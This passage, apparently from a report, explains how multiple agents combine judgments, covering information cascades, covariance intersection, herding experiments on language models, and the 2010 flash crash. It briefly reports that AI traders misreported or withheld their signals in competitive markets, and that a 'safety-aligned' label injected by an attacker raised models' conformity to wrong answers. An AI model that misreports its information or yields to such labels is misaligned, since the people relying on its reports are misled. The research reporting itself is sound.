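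If the evidence falls short of the condition by an average of δ, the error limit rises only by δ. The condition also isn't necessary for the exchange to work. Suppose the agents estimate the probability that both coins are heads, instead of whether they match. From its own coin alone, an agent reports 0 for tails and 0.5 for heads. If both coins are heads, the second agent receives 0.5, infers that the first saw heads and reports 1. The exchange works even though the coins are still complements, since the first coin reduces the squared error by about 0.06 and the second by about 0.13.

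### Sending a different message

Agents may do better by sending a different short message than by repeating their verdicts. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each receive a number. The numbers are either equal or next to each other, and the agents have to judge which.

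Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100 and both agents hold 50. Each agent knows that the other holds 49, 50 or 51. Any particular pair of equal numbers is somewhat more likely than any particular pair of neighbours, but less than twice as likely, so the other agent is more likely to hold 49 or 51 than 50. Both agents therefore say "different". They agree immediately, but they are wrong because their numbers are equal.

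An agent holding 1 or 100 would have only one possible neighbour and would have said "same". The first round therefore rules out 1 and 100, the second rules out 2 and 99, and so on. The agents agree on the wrong answer for 49 rounds and switch to the right one in the 50th. If each had said whether its number was odd or even, they would have known the answer straight away.

Agreement also becomes less reliable as the information is split among more agents. Suppose two agents each hold a random digit and have to name the last digit of their sum. Each agent sees every answer as equally likely. If a correct answer of 0 earns a slightly larger reward, they will agree on 0 at once and be right one time in ten. Three agents that have to name two such digits, one for the sum of the first and second agents' digits and one for the sum of the second and third, will get both right one time in a hundred.

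But if some short exchange would lead to a good decision, an algorithm by Bedaywi and colleagues can design one that does nearly as well. The length of the designed exchange doesn't depend on how many things the agents might observe. The algorithm's assumption that a good short exchange exists is weaker than the substitutes condition, which implies it.

The exchange that the algorithm designs can be exponentially longer than the best one. There is a proof that no efficient method for reaching perfect decisions can avoid this in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The algorithm also needs to know in advance how likely each combination of observations is and how much each action would be worth. A payment company designing a risk signal from years of records could plausibly know this, but two agents that have just met are much less likely to.

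### AI traders reading one another's prices

All these results assume that agents reason perfectly. Galanis tested whether language models could work out what other traders knew from the prices those traders set. In each market, three AI traders took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds. They traded a security that paid 1 if a company's profits exceeded £1 million, or a similar figure, and 0 otherwise. Whether profits exceeded that figure depended on three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in a particular country had passed a target.

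In every market, the traders' signals together determined the answer, and every security was separable. A security is separable if, whatever beliefs the traders start from, at least one of them has a reason to move the price while the security's true value is still in doubt. A security that pays if two coins are both heads is separable, but one that pays if they match isn't, because at a price of 0.50 neither trader has a reason to trade.

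Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that the prices of separable securities eventually reflect all the traders' information if the traders are fully rational, even if they trade strategically. So when a market in this experiment failed, the cause was how the agents reasoned and traded, or the limited number of rounds, not the kind of security.

Galanis used four structures. For each one, the table shows the prices that three perfect reasoners would set in turn if each aimed only to profit in the current round. It also shows the probability that the median market of actual AI traders assigned to the right answer.

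| Structure | Each trader sees | The answer is yes if | True signals | Ideal prices | Median probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two signals are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
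| Very hard | Two signals | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

In the very hard structure, the first trader sees the second and third signals, the second trader sees the first and third, and the third trader sees the first and second. A perfect third trader would reason like this:

1. The first trader set the price at 0.5. If it had seen two noes, it would have known that there couldn't be exactly two yeses and set the price at 0. So at least one of the second and third signals is yes.
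2. The second trader also knew this. If it had seen a no for the third signal, it would have concluded that the second signal was yes. It could see that the first signal was yes too, so it would have set the price at 1.
3. It left the price at 0.5 instead, so the third signal must be yes. All three signals are then yes, the answer is no, and the right price is 0.

The crucial evidence is that a price didn't move. The setup is based on a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see one another's hats but not their own. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but they showed no sign of recognising it in their comments during trading. People also find such problems hard, and most manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

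The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and twelve teams built from eight models. Across the four structures, the median market gave the right answer a probability of 0.91. The average was much worse, because some markets ended up giving the wrong answer a probability close to 1. Teams of more capable models had fewer of these failures. Telling a second wave of traders what had happened in the first made no detectable difference.

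### Messages and newer models

Letting the traders post public messages didn't improve accuracy either, although the experiment was large enough to detect an average effect as small as about 7% of the standard deviation of the error measure. But the messages were cheap talk, free to send and impossible to check, and the traders were competing for profit. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public messages only 40, and they withheld or misreported their signals more often in the harder structures. In theory, a truthful exchange would have solved all four structures. We can therefore infer little from this result about what cooperative agents would gain from sharing evidence.

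In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with three models that were then at the frontier: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the right price rose from 69% to 81% in the easy structure and from 69% to 100% in the medium one. In the hard structure it reached 51%, compared with 44% for the four most capable teams from January. The very hard structure was different:

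| Final price in the very hard structure | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the right answer | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| Within 0.1 of the wrong answer | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

The better models were confidently wrong much less often, but they didn't find the right answer more often. This helps an agent that reads the price, since it would rarely place a large order based on a confident but wrong price. But it shouldn't take a price near 0.5 as proof that nobody knows the answer, because the traders in these markets always had enough evidence between them to settle the question. Later models may do better at this kind of reasoning.

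### When the receiver has contrary evidence

So far the agents have combined their information as equals. But often an agent has good reason to trust a judgment it receives from another agent more than its own, yet also has evidence against that judgment.

In *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two grounds for trusting an expert. A database expert has more information than the receiver, while an analyst expert is better at judging what information shows. If a database expert has all of the receiver's evidence and more, the receiver can adopt its probability. With an analyst expert, the receiver should adopt the probability the expert would give if the expert also had the receiver's evidence.

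Suppose the screening agent puts the probability of fraud at 43%, or odds of 3:4, and the purchasing agent has a report showing that the supplier passed a factory inspection. Honest suppliers pass 90% of the time and fraudulent ones 15%, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 15 to 90, or 1/6. If the screening agent has already taken the report into account, the estimate should stay at 43%. If it hasn't, and the inspection is independent of the evidence it used, the odds fall to 1:8, or about 11%. The purchasing agent needs to know whether the screening agent used the report, and a list of the screening agent's sources would be enough to show this.

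Other philosophers disagree about whether an authority's verdict should replace the receiver's own reasons or be one more reason among them. Joseph Raz argued for replacement in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), mainly for decisions about what to do. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator expect a decision based on each side's reasons. If the loser then weighs those reasons again to decide whether to comply, the arbitration was pointless. Linda Zagzebski extended the argument to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

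Their best argument is about track records. Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the receiver answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the authority will be right on 79% of those. A receiver that sometimes uses its own answer when they disagree will therefore do worse than one that always defers, unless it can identify the cases where its own answer is more likely to be right.

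Jennifer Lackey objects that if an authority's word replaces people's own reasons, they have no protection when the authority goes badly wrong. Followers may have had good grounds to trust a religious leader who then tells them something outrageous. If they have set aside all their own reasons for doubting it, they have no basis for objecting. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Lackey argues that we should treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is one piece of evidence to weigh among others.

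Raz partly answers this by allowing that some mistakes are clear even to someone who hasn't redone the work. If exactly one number in a long sum has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total must be wrong, however small the error. Similarly, a purchasing agent could reject a flag that names a different company. But the receiver still needs some reasons of its own to spot clear mistakes, and this doesn't help with serious mistakes that are hard to see.

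Weighing handles strong contrary evidence better. Suppose the authority, which is right 90% of the time, says a supplier is solvent, and the purchasing agent has independent evidence of insolvency that is right 99% of the time. The odds are then 11:1 that the authority is wrong. But the agent has to judge the strength of its own evidence, and the authority may be better at this. If the agent believes its evidence is right 99% of the time but the true figure is 70%, it will confidently overrule the authority and be wrong in 79% of such cases.

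Replacement therefore makes most sense for evidence that the authority has already considered, since even a perfect reasoner would be wrong to count it twice. If the purchasing agent has evidence the authority hasn't seen, it should often send that evidence over and ask for a new estimate. The screening agent can then judge what the inspection report is worth without revealing anything about its own evidence.

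## Copied judgments and information cascades

The purchasing agent had to find out whether the screening agent's estimate already took the inspection report into account. This problem grows when several agents send judgments, because any two of them may have used the same evidence, and some may have copied others. Premise 2 requires that a signal rest on evidence the receiver hasn't already counted, and the receiver can rarely tell whether it does from the signal alone.

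### Three agents who all report 0.7

Suppose the purchasing agent starts at even odds that the pump supplier is reliable. Three other agents also started at even odds, looked into the supplier, and now each report a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7:3. If they used independent evidence, the purchasing agent should multiply:

(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 12.7, or a probability of about 0.93

If all three read the same article in a trade magazine, the second and third reports add nothing, and the probability should stay at 0.7. There are also cases in between:

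| What the three agents used | Combined odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 12.7:1 | 0.93 |
| The same article, plus separate records of their own | 6.5:1 | 0.87 |
| Two sources, one of which two agents share | 5.4:1 | 0.84 |
| The same article and nothing else | 2.3:1 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the article has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 and each agent's own records have a ratio of 5/3, which multiply to give 7/3. The purchasing agent should count the article's ratio once and the records' ratio three times.

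The agent receives the same three numbers in every row, so it can tell which row applies only from their provenance. It doesn't have to read the article, though in the second row it needs some idea of how strong the article's evidence is. If it should order only when the probability is above 0.9, it should order only in the first row.

The mistake grows quickly with the number of copies. An agent that treated ten copies of the same 0.7 estimate as independent would be 99.98% sure.

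### Merging estimates when nobody knows the overlap

Engineers ran into this problem in sensor networks. Each sensor merges its neighbours' estimates with its own and passes on the result, so a sensor can receive its own estimate back through a loop and count it as new evidence. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a merging rule called covariance intersection, which avoids overconfidence from this double counting even when nobody knows how much the estimates have in common.

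Write a and b for two estimates, such as positions on a map. Their covariance matrices, P_a and P_b, describe how large the errors tend to be in each direction and how they vary together. The merged estimate x and its covariance P are:

P⁻¹ = ωP_a⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_b⁻¹

x = P(ωP_a⁻¹a + (1 − ω)P_b⁻¹b)

The user picks the weight ω between 0 and 1 that makes P smallest, for example by total variance. The usual rule for independent estimates is the same except that both weights are 1. Because the weights here add up to 1, information that both estimates contain counts only once.

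For example, two tracking agents estimate the position of the truck carrying the pumps. Agent A is more precise from east to west and agent B from north to south. The variances, in square kilometres, are in brackets:

| | Distance east | Distance north |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 km (1) | 5 km (4) |
| Agent B | 12 km (4) | 7 km (1) |
| Merged as if independent | 10.4 km (0.8) | 6.6 km (0.8) |
| Merged by covariance intersection | 10.4 km (1.6) | 6.6 km (1.6) |

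The two agents are mirror images, so the best ω is ½. The variance in each direction is then 1/(½ × 1 + ½ × ¼) = 1.6.

Both rules give the same position for the truck, but covariance intersection gives twice the variance. If the agents' errors are independent, 0.8 is correct and 1.6 is too high. If the errors always move together, perhaps because both agents use the same faulty satellite signal, the true variance is 1.44. The usual rule's 0.8 is then too low, while covariance intersection's 1.6 is still high enough. Covariance intersection never overstates the precision of its result as long as the original estimates don't overstate theirs.

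This rule is safe, but it can discard useful information. When there is only one quantity to estimate, it keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other.

The same idea works for probabilities. Starting from even odds, the receiver raises each agent's odds to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, and multiplies the results. Three reports of 0.7 then give 0.7 whatever the powers are. That is right if the agents all read the same article, but much too low if their evidence was independent. This method is a sensible default when overconfidence would be harmful and the receiver can't find out where the agents' evidence came from.

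### How rational copying starts

In the cases so far, agents shared sources without knowing it. Agents can also copy one another deliberately, for good reasons, and still lose most of the evidence they hold between them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this happens.

In their model, agents decide one after another whether to adopt something. In the running example, purchasing agents decide in turn whether to order from the same new supplier, which is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. An agent gains as much by ordering from a reliable supplier as it loses by ordering from an unreliable one, so it should order if it thinks the supplier is probably reliable. Each agent runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time. It sees earlier agents' decisions but not their test results,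 and it tosses a coin if the two options look equally good.

1. The first agent follows its own test, so its decision reveals the result.
2. If the first agent ordered and the second agent's test is also favourable, the second orders too. If the second agent's test is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. Now suppose both have ordered. The third agent knows that the first test was favourable, and that the second probably was. The second agent would have ordered with probability 0.85 if the supplier was reliable and 0.65 if it wasn't, so its order has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Together the two orders give odds of about 3:1, or 75%. An unfavourable test brings the third agent down only to 57%, so it orders whatever its test shows.
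4. The fourth agent realises this and learns nothing from the third agent's order. It is in the same position as the third agent was, so it also orders regardless of its test, and so does everyone after it.

In an information cascade, each agent rationally copies earlier choices and ignores its own evidence. The copied choice can be a refusal. If the first two agents choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third agent decides as if it were the first.

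The chance of a wrong cascade follows directly. If the supplier is reliable, the first two agents both order with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and both refuse with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise they disagree and the process restarts. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong choice is therefore

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 25%

The chance that no cascade has started after ten agents is only about 0.04%. From then on, later agents do little better than one agent would do alone, although the evidence they hold between them would soon settle the question:

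| Accuracy of each test | One agent alone is wrong | Cascade is wrong | Majority of 11 visible tests is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

With 101 visible tests that are each right 70% of the time, the majority would be wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. The error rate approaches zero as the number of visible tests grows.

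An outsider who sees two more orders than refusals should put the probability that the supplier is reliable at 75%. The estimate should still be 75% if there are 2,000 more orders than refusals, because every order after the start of the cascade was a copy. Counting all 2,000 as evidence would be a far worse mistake than counting the trade magazine article three times.

Information is lost when agents' yes-or-no decisions stop depending on their test results, before anyone counts the decisions. In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, knowing the difference between the numbers of adoptions and rejections is as useful to an agent as knowing the full history of choices.

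### Ninety-nine diners with the right information

Banerjee (1992) independently reached similar conclusions in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In one example, 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private information favouring B, but the one person whose information favours A chooses first.

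The first person goes to A. The second person's information cancels out the first's, so the second also goes to A because of its slight initial advantage. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice and goes to A too. All 100 end up at A, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better.

If the second person had followed their own information, the third would have noticed the disagreement and chosen B, and so would everyone after them. The second person made the best choice for themselves but deprived the other 98 of evidence. Banerjee calls this harm to others a herd externality.

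In Banerjee's model, people choose from a vast range of options, only one of which is right, and some people have no information. If half the people have a lead and half of those leads are correct, there is a one in three chance that nobody ever picks the right option, however many people choose. If everyone chose without looking at the others, about a quarter of a large population would find it.

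One remedy is to hide the early choices. If the first 11 purchasing agents couldn't see one another's choices, each would be wrong 30% of the time, which is slightly worse than copying. But all later agents could see 11 independent choices and would be wrong no more than about 8% of the time, compared with 25% in a cascade. This is easier to arrange for AI agents than for diners, because whoever runs the system can decide what each agent sees.

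### What breaks a cascade

**Evidence that everyone can see.** A cascade rests on very little information, however many agents have joined it. Suppose the purchasing agents are all ordering and somebody publishes an unfavourable test of the supplier. Before seeing it, the next agent with an unfavourable test of its own was only 57% confident that ordering was right. It will therefore decide not to order if the published test is right more than 57% of the time. This means a published test can stop thousands of agents from copying even if it is less reliable than any one agent's own test.

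More frequent public disclosures make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that the 1,000th agent would be in a correct cascade when each agent's private evidence is right 75% of the time. It was 81% with no public disclosures, 86% with an average of one per 1,000 agents, and 98% with ten. But weak public evidence released before anyone has chosen can leave some agents worse off, because it can make the first choices less informative.

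An agent with better private evidence can also break a cascade if it decides late enough. In the example, it would follow its own test if that test was right more than about 75% of the time. If the best-informed agent goes first, everyone else copies it, and nobody learns what the others know. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least accurate agents to decide first. They doubt that people would adopt this order on their own, but a designer of AI agents could impose it.

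**Finer messages.** The third purchasing agent is 88% confident after a favourable test and 57% confident after an unfavourable one. It orders either way, so the fourth agent can't infer the test result from the order. If the third agent reported its confidence, or ordered more pumps when it was more confident, the fourth could work out the result and no cascade would start. Banerjee notes more generally that herding causes no harm when choices always reveal the information behind them. But choices may not be able to reveal this much in practice, for example because machines come in only a few sizes. A marketplace that passes on confidence levels instead of purchase counts would avoid some of this problem, as long as its agents know how to interpret the numbers.

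If the agents were trading a security that pays 1 if the supplier is reliable and 0 otherwise, the price would rise from 0.50 to 0.70 after one purchase and to 0.84 after a second. A third trader with an unfavourable test would value the security at 0.70, so it would sell rather than overpay by copying the first two. The sale would reveal its information to everyone else.

*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that price adjustments prevent herding when traders are uncertain only about how an event affects an asset's value. If traders are also unsure whether the event has happened, herding can occur, but it need not distort prices, because prices respond less to trades made during it. If they are also unsure how well informed other traders are, herding can push prices well away from the asset's value for a time.

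A fixed price offers no such protection, because a $180 pump costs the same after 1,000 orders as before the first. Download counts and reputation scores have the same weakness, since following a popular choice costs no more than following an unpopular one.

### A music market for language models

Cascade theory assumes perfect reasoners, and real agents might copy more or less than it predicts. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a version of Music Lab, an experiment first run on people. In the original, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let participants listen to unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers ran several separate "worlds", each with its own download counts, to find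 out whether the same songs would succeed in all of them.

Hashemi and colleagues used 48 newly generated songs and gave the models only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It looked at all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised the song's recommendation count by one before the next agent took its turn.

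For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 worlds:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts.
- In eight weak-influence worlds, 720 agents each saw the counts, with the songs in random order.
- In eight strong-influence worlds, 720 agents each saw the counts, with the most recommended songs at the top.

This came to 168,480 agents in total. All the agents in a world used the same model.

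To measure how far visible counts shifted the recommendations, the researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(i) log[p(i)/q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share of recommendations in a world with visible counts, and q(i) is its share in the independent world. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. Counts changed the recommendations of every model. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

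The average combines very different results from models that reason before answering and models that don't. The eight non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Models that scored higher on a general intelligence benchmark also tended to diverge less.

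The same model could make different songs popular in different worlds. Among non-reasoning models under strong influence, a song's share of recommendations differed between two worlds by an average of 2.9 percentage points, which is large given that the average song's share was only 2.1%. The gap between two random groups of independent agents was 0.3 points. Reasoning models were only slightly less predictable than people on average, and under strong influence three of them were slightly more predictable than people.

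Early agents strongly influenced these outcomes. The table shows how closely songs' popularity matched their appeal to independent agents and the choices of the first 30 agents in the same world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
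| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The "appeal" columns cover all the recommendations in a world, while the "first 30" columns compare the early choices only with later ones. Agents using the same model like many of the same songs anyway, so some of the match with the first 30 agents would occur without copying. The difference between the two correlations is better evidence of copying, and it was much larger for non-reasoning models. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices with a correlation of 0.998, while appeal predicted popularity with a correlation of only 0.12.

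### Whether the models corrected themselves

An early mistake matters less if later agents undo it. Hashemi and colleagues tested for this by splitting each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checking which half better matched the songs' independent appeal. People's choices moved towards independent appeal in 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds. Their average correlation with it rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the correlation rose in some cases and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. Reasoning models were less susceptible to begin with, but they didn't reliably correct themselves either. Longer runs might have led to more correction.

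People could correct themselves because their choices kept reflecting their own tastes. Correction can't happen this way in a strict cascade, because everyone's choices stop depending on what they know. Many of the model populations seem to have been closer to a strict cascade, though their choices always kept at least some connection with independent appeal.

The size of the difference between models and people is uncertain because their experiments differed. People listened to songs by unknown bands, chose how many to sample, and could download them. The models read lyrics, always sampled four songs, and made recommendations instead of downloading. Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid and the models saw them in a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark and say that a matched experiment with people is needed.

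People tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, which most of the models hardly did. Some of the apparent human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a response to a song's position in the list rather than its popularity.

The comparisons between models are more reliable, because all the models did the same task. Letting agents sample 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75 but left the models in almost the same order. Making the non-reasoning models' answers less random didn't reduce herding.

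But following the counts wasn't necessarily a mistake here, because there was no correct song, and an agent asked to recommend songs to others might reasonably consider what others had recommended. The experiment shows that the counts soon stopped being a good guide to what agents would have chosen by themselves, but not how often agents would copy a wrong answer to a factual question. All 13 models are older than the current generation, and the link with benchmark scores suggests that newer ones would herd less on a task this simple.

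Even if the agents can't see such counts, the counts can be misleading when the agents share a model. The two halves of each independent population agreed almost exactly because they used the same model. If 500 copies of one model recommend a supplier without seeing one another's answers, they may all have made the same mistake. The receiver would need to know which model each of them used.

### Two out of ten and twenty out of a hundred

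The same count can also mean different things in groups of different sizes. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small open model, Mistral 7B, whether it would share a political post. The prompt told it to act as a social media user trying to maximise engagement and stated how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of numbers, using four posts.

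Whether the agent shared a post depended on both how many of its contacts had shared it and how many contacts it had. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same proportion, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. With 20 contacts, the agent became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them (about 6) had. With 152 contacts, this happened at about 10% (about 15).

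Whether this makes sense depends on why the other contacts didn't share the post. If they haven't seen it, 20 independent endorsements are much stronger evidence than two. If they saw it and decided not to share it, 80 refusals and 20 endorsements are stronger evidence against the post than eight refusals and two endorsements, so the agent should have become less willing to share it. If the 20 all copied one account, they are no stronger evidence than a single endorsement. The prompt gave the agent no way to distinguish these cases, though an agent told to maximise engagement may not have considered whether the endorsements were good evidence.

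The post's content also affected whether the agent shared it. When one of three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it supported gun rights, but no more than 23% of the time if it was any of the other three posts. In a simulated network where agents had two contacts on average, the gun-rights post could spread from about 1.6% of the agents to about 73%. The reach of the other posts grew more gradually as the number of initial sharers increased.

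Baumann and Starnini could predict these cascades well from the responses of single agents, but only if they measured the responses separately for each number of contacts. When they used an average, their predictions were often badly wrong, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. Someone testing an agent before deployment would therefore need to use the group sizes it will encounter. The results come from one model and one prompt, so the percentages may not apply to other agents.

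### Whose answers the models copied

Unlike judgments of songs and political posts, the questions in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) have correct answers. The study tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and judging the lengths of lines. Each model saw seven supposed peers give the same wrong answer without arguing for it. The study measured conformity as how often a model gave up the answer it had reached alone and adopted theirs.

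The researchers also varied who the peers were. In some trials the model and its peers belonged to arbitrary blue and green groups. In others the peers were AI assistants or humans, or came from the same or a different family of models.

| Peers who gave the wrong answer | Conformity when answering at once | Conformity when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
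| Another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Even the arbitrary colours affected copying. Models that answered immediately copied their peers 16.4% of the time if the peers shared their colour and 4.2% if they didn't. The effect is stronger in people. In a 1990 study that Soffer and colleagues cite, conformity was 32% with no groups, 58% with the participant's own group and 8% with another group.

Models from the same family are likely to share training data and mistakes, so a model should usually learn less from their agreement than from the agreement of outsiders. But when the models answered immediately, they adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time if the peers came from their own family and 6.9% if they came from another. This is close to the opposite of what they should do under premise 2. The increase for their own family was not statistically significant by itself, though the decrease for the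 other family was. The other family was always GPT, so the result may not hold for every pair.

Soffer and colleagues also added one peer who gave the correct answer. In classic experiments with people, a single ally greatly reduces conformity. For models answering at once, an ally from the same group as the majority made no detectable difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally didn't, conformity rose to 21.4%. The models responded to the group labels in a way unrelated to how much evidence the answers provided.

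Labels that seem relevant can mislead too. When the wrong majority carried a "safety-aligned" label, conformity rose from 13.3% to 19.6%. The label contained no evidence about the question, and an attacker could easily add it to a message unless the receiver could verify it.

When models reasoned before answering, their conformity to a wrong majority with no group label halved, and group labels no longer had a significant effect on average when the peers were unanimous. But resisting peers is only useful when they are wrong, and Soffer and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Qu, Fu and Hu, which found that reasoning also makes models less willing to accept a correct consensus. A model that resists its peers more is therefore not necessarily better at telling copied judgments from independent ones.

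Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's judgment before it sees anyone else's, much as Banerjee suggested hiding early choices. This stops the agents from copying one another, but they may still have read the same article or run on the same model. A useful provenance record would therefore list each agent's sources, the model it used and any other agents' answers it saw before giving its own.

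## When acting on a signal changes the signal

Such a record would show the purchasing agent which judgments were copies, but not whether earlier judgments had changed the supplier itself. Premise 3 requires that reactions to a signal don't distort it. They would distort it if buyers cancelled orders because of the flag on the pump supplier and left it too short of cash to deliver on time. Any new flags would then rest on fresh evidence of late deliveries, unlike the copied choices in a cascade, but the first flag would have caused the delays.

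### How a loop multiplies a shock

A feedback loop is a process in which reactions to a signal change the signal, which causes further reactions. Suppose a falling price forces some investors to sell, and each forced sale lowers the price enough to trigger g further sales on average. Those sales trigger g² more, and so on:

total sales = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

| g | Total sales from one initial sale | Share of the total that the loop added |
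|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 95% |
| 1 or more | No limit | |

In practice the selling stops when investors have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive. A small change in g matters far more near 1 than near 0. Raising g from 0.2 to 0.25 adds less than a tenth to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

For forced sales, g is the product of two quantities: how far each dollar of selling lowers the price, and how many dollars of selling a given fall in price forces. If $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.1%, and each 0.1% fall forces another $500,000 of sales, g is 0.5. A shortage of buyers makes each sale lower the price more, and heavy borrowing makes each fall in price force more sales.

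An agent that sees only the total number of flags against the pump supplier can't tell how many the feedback loop added. If each flag leads to an average of 0.5 more, the supplier's own conduct caused five out of ten flags. If each leads to an average of 0.9 more, it caused only one.

Reactions to a price change often counteract it. When tin gets more expensive, can makers buy less of it, which limits the price rise. In this case g is negative, and at −0.5 a shock shrinks to two-thirds of its original size. Hayek's argument relies on reactions of this kind. Problems arise when a falling price makes people sell or a rising price makes them buy.

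### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program's target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

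Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated what followed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' report at length, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises it. The "fast traders" in this timeline are firms whose programs buy and sell all day but hold little at any moment.

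| New York time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 pm | Worries about European debt have unsettled investors. Waiting buy orders total about $2.65 billion, down from $6 billion in the morning. |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. Fast traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs buy, and the fast traders build up about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The fast traders sell about 2,000 of these contracts while trading nearly 140,000 in all. The program speeds up, and the price falls about 3%. |
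| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting buy orders are down to $58 million. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to recover. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes, having sold into a rising market for several minutes. |
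| 3:08 | The price is almost back to where it was before the drop. |

The only market signal the program used was volume. High volume usually means that many people are willing to buy, so a seller can sell more without moving the price much. But between 2:41 and 2:44, the fast traders traded about 70 contracts for every one-contract change in their holdings. If two traders pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, the recorded volume is 10,000, and a program with this rule will sell 900 more, even though nobody has become more willing to hold them.

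The program's own sales could also raise the volume it responded to. Suppose each contract it sold led to five contracts of trading in the next minute, as fast traders passed it on. The program would then sell another 0.45 of a contract in response, so g would be 0.45. This loop could make the selling much faster, but it couldn't increase the total because the order stopped at 75,000 contracts.

A better signal was available without asking anyone for reasons. The exchange published the buy and sell orders waiting at the nearest ten price steps in each direction. A program that slowed down as the buy orders ran out would have been responding to the quantity that mattered, even without knowing why the orders were disappearing.

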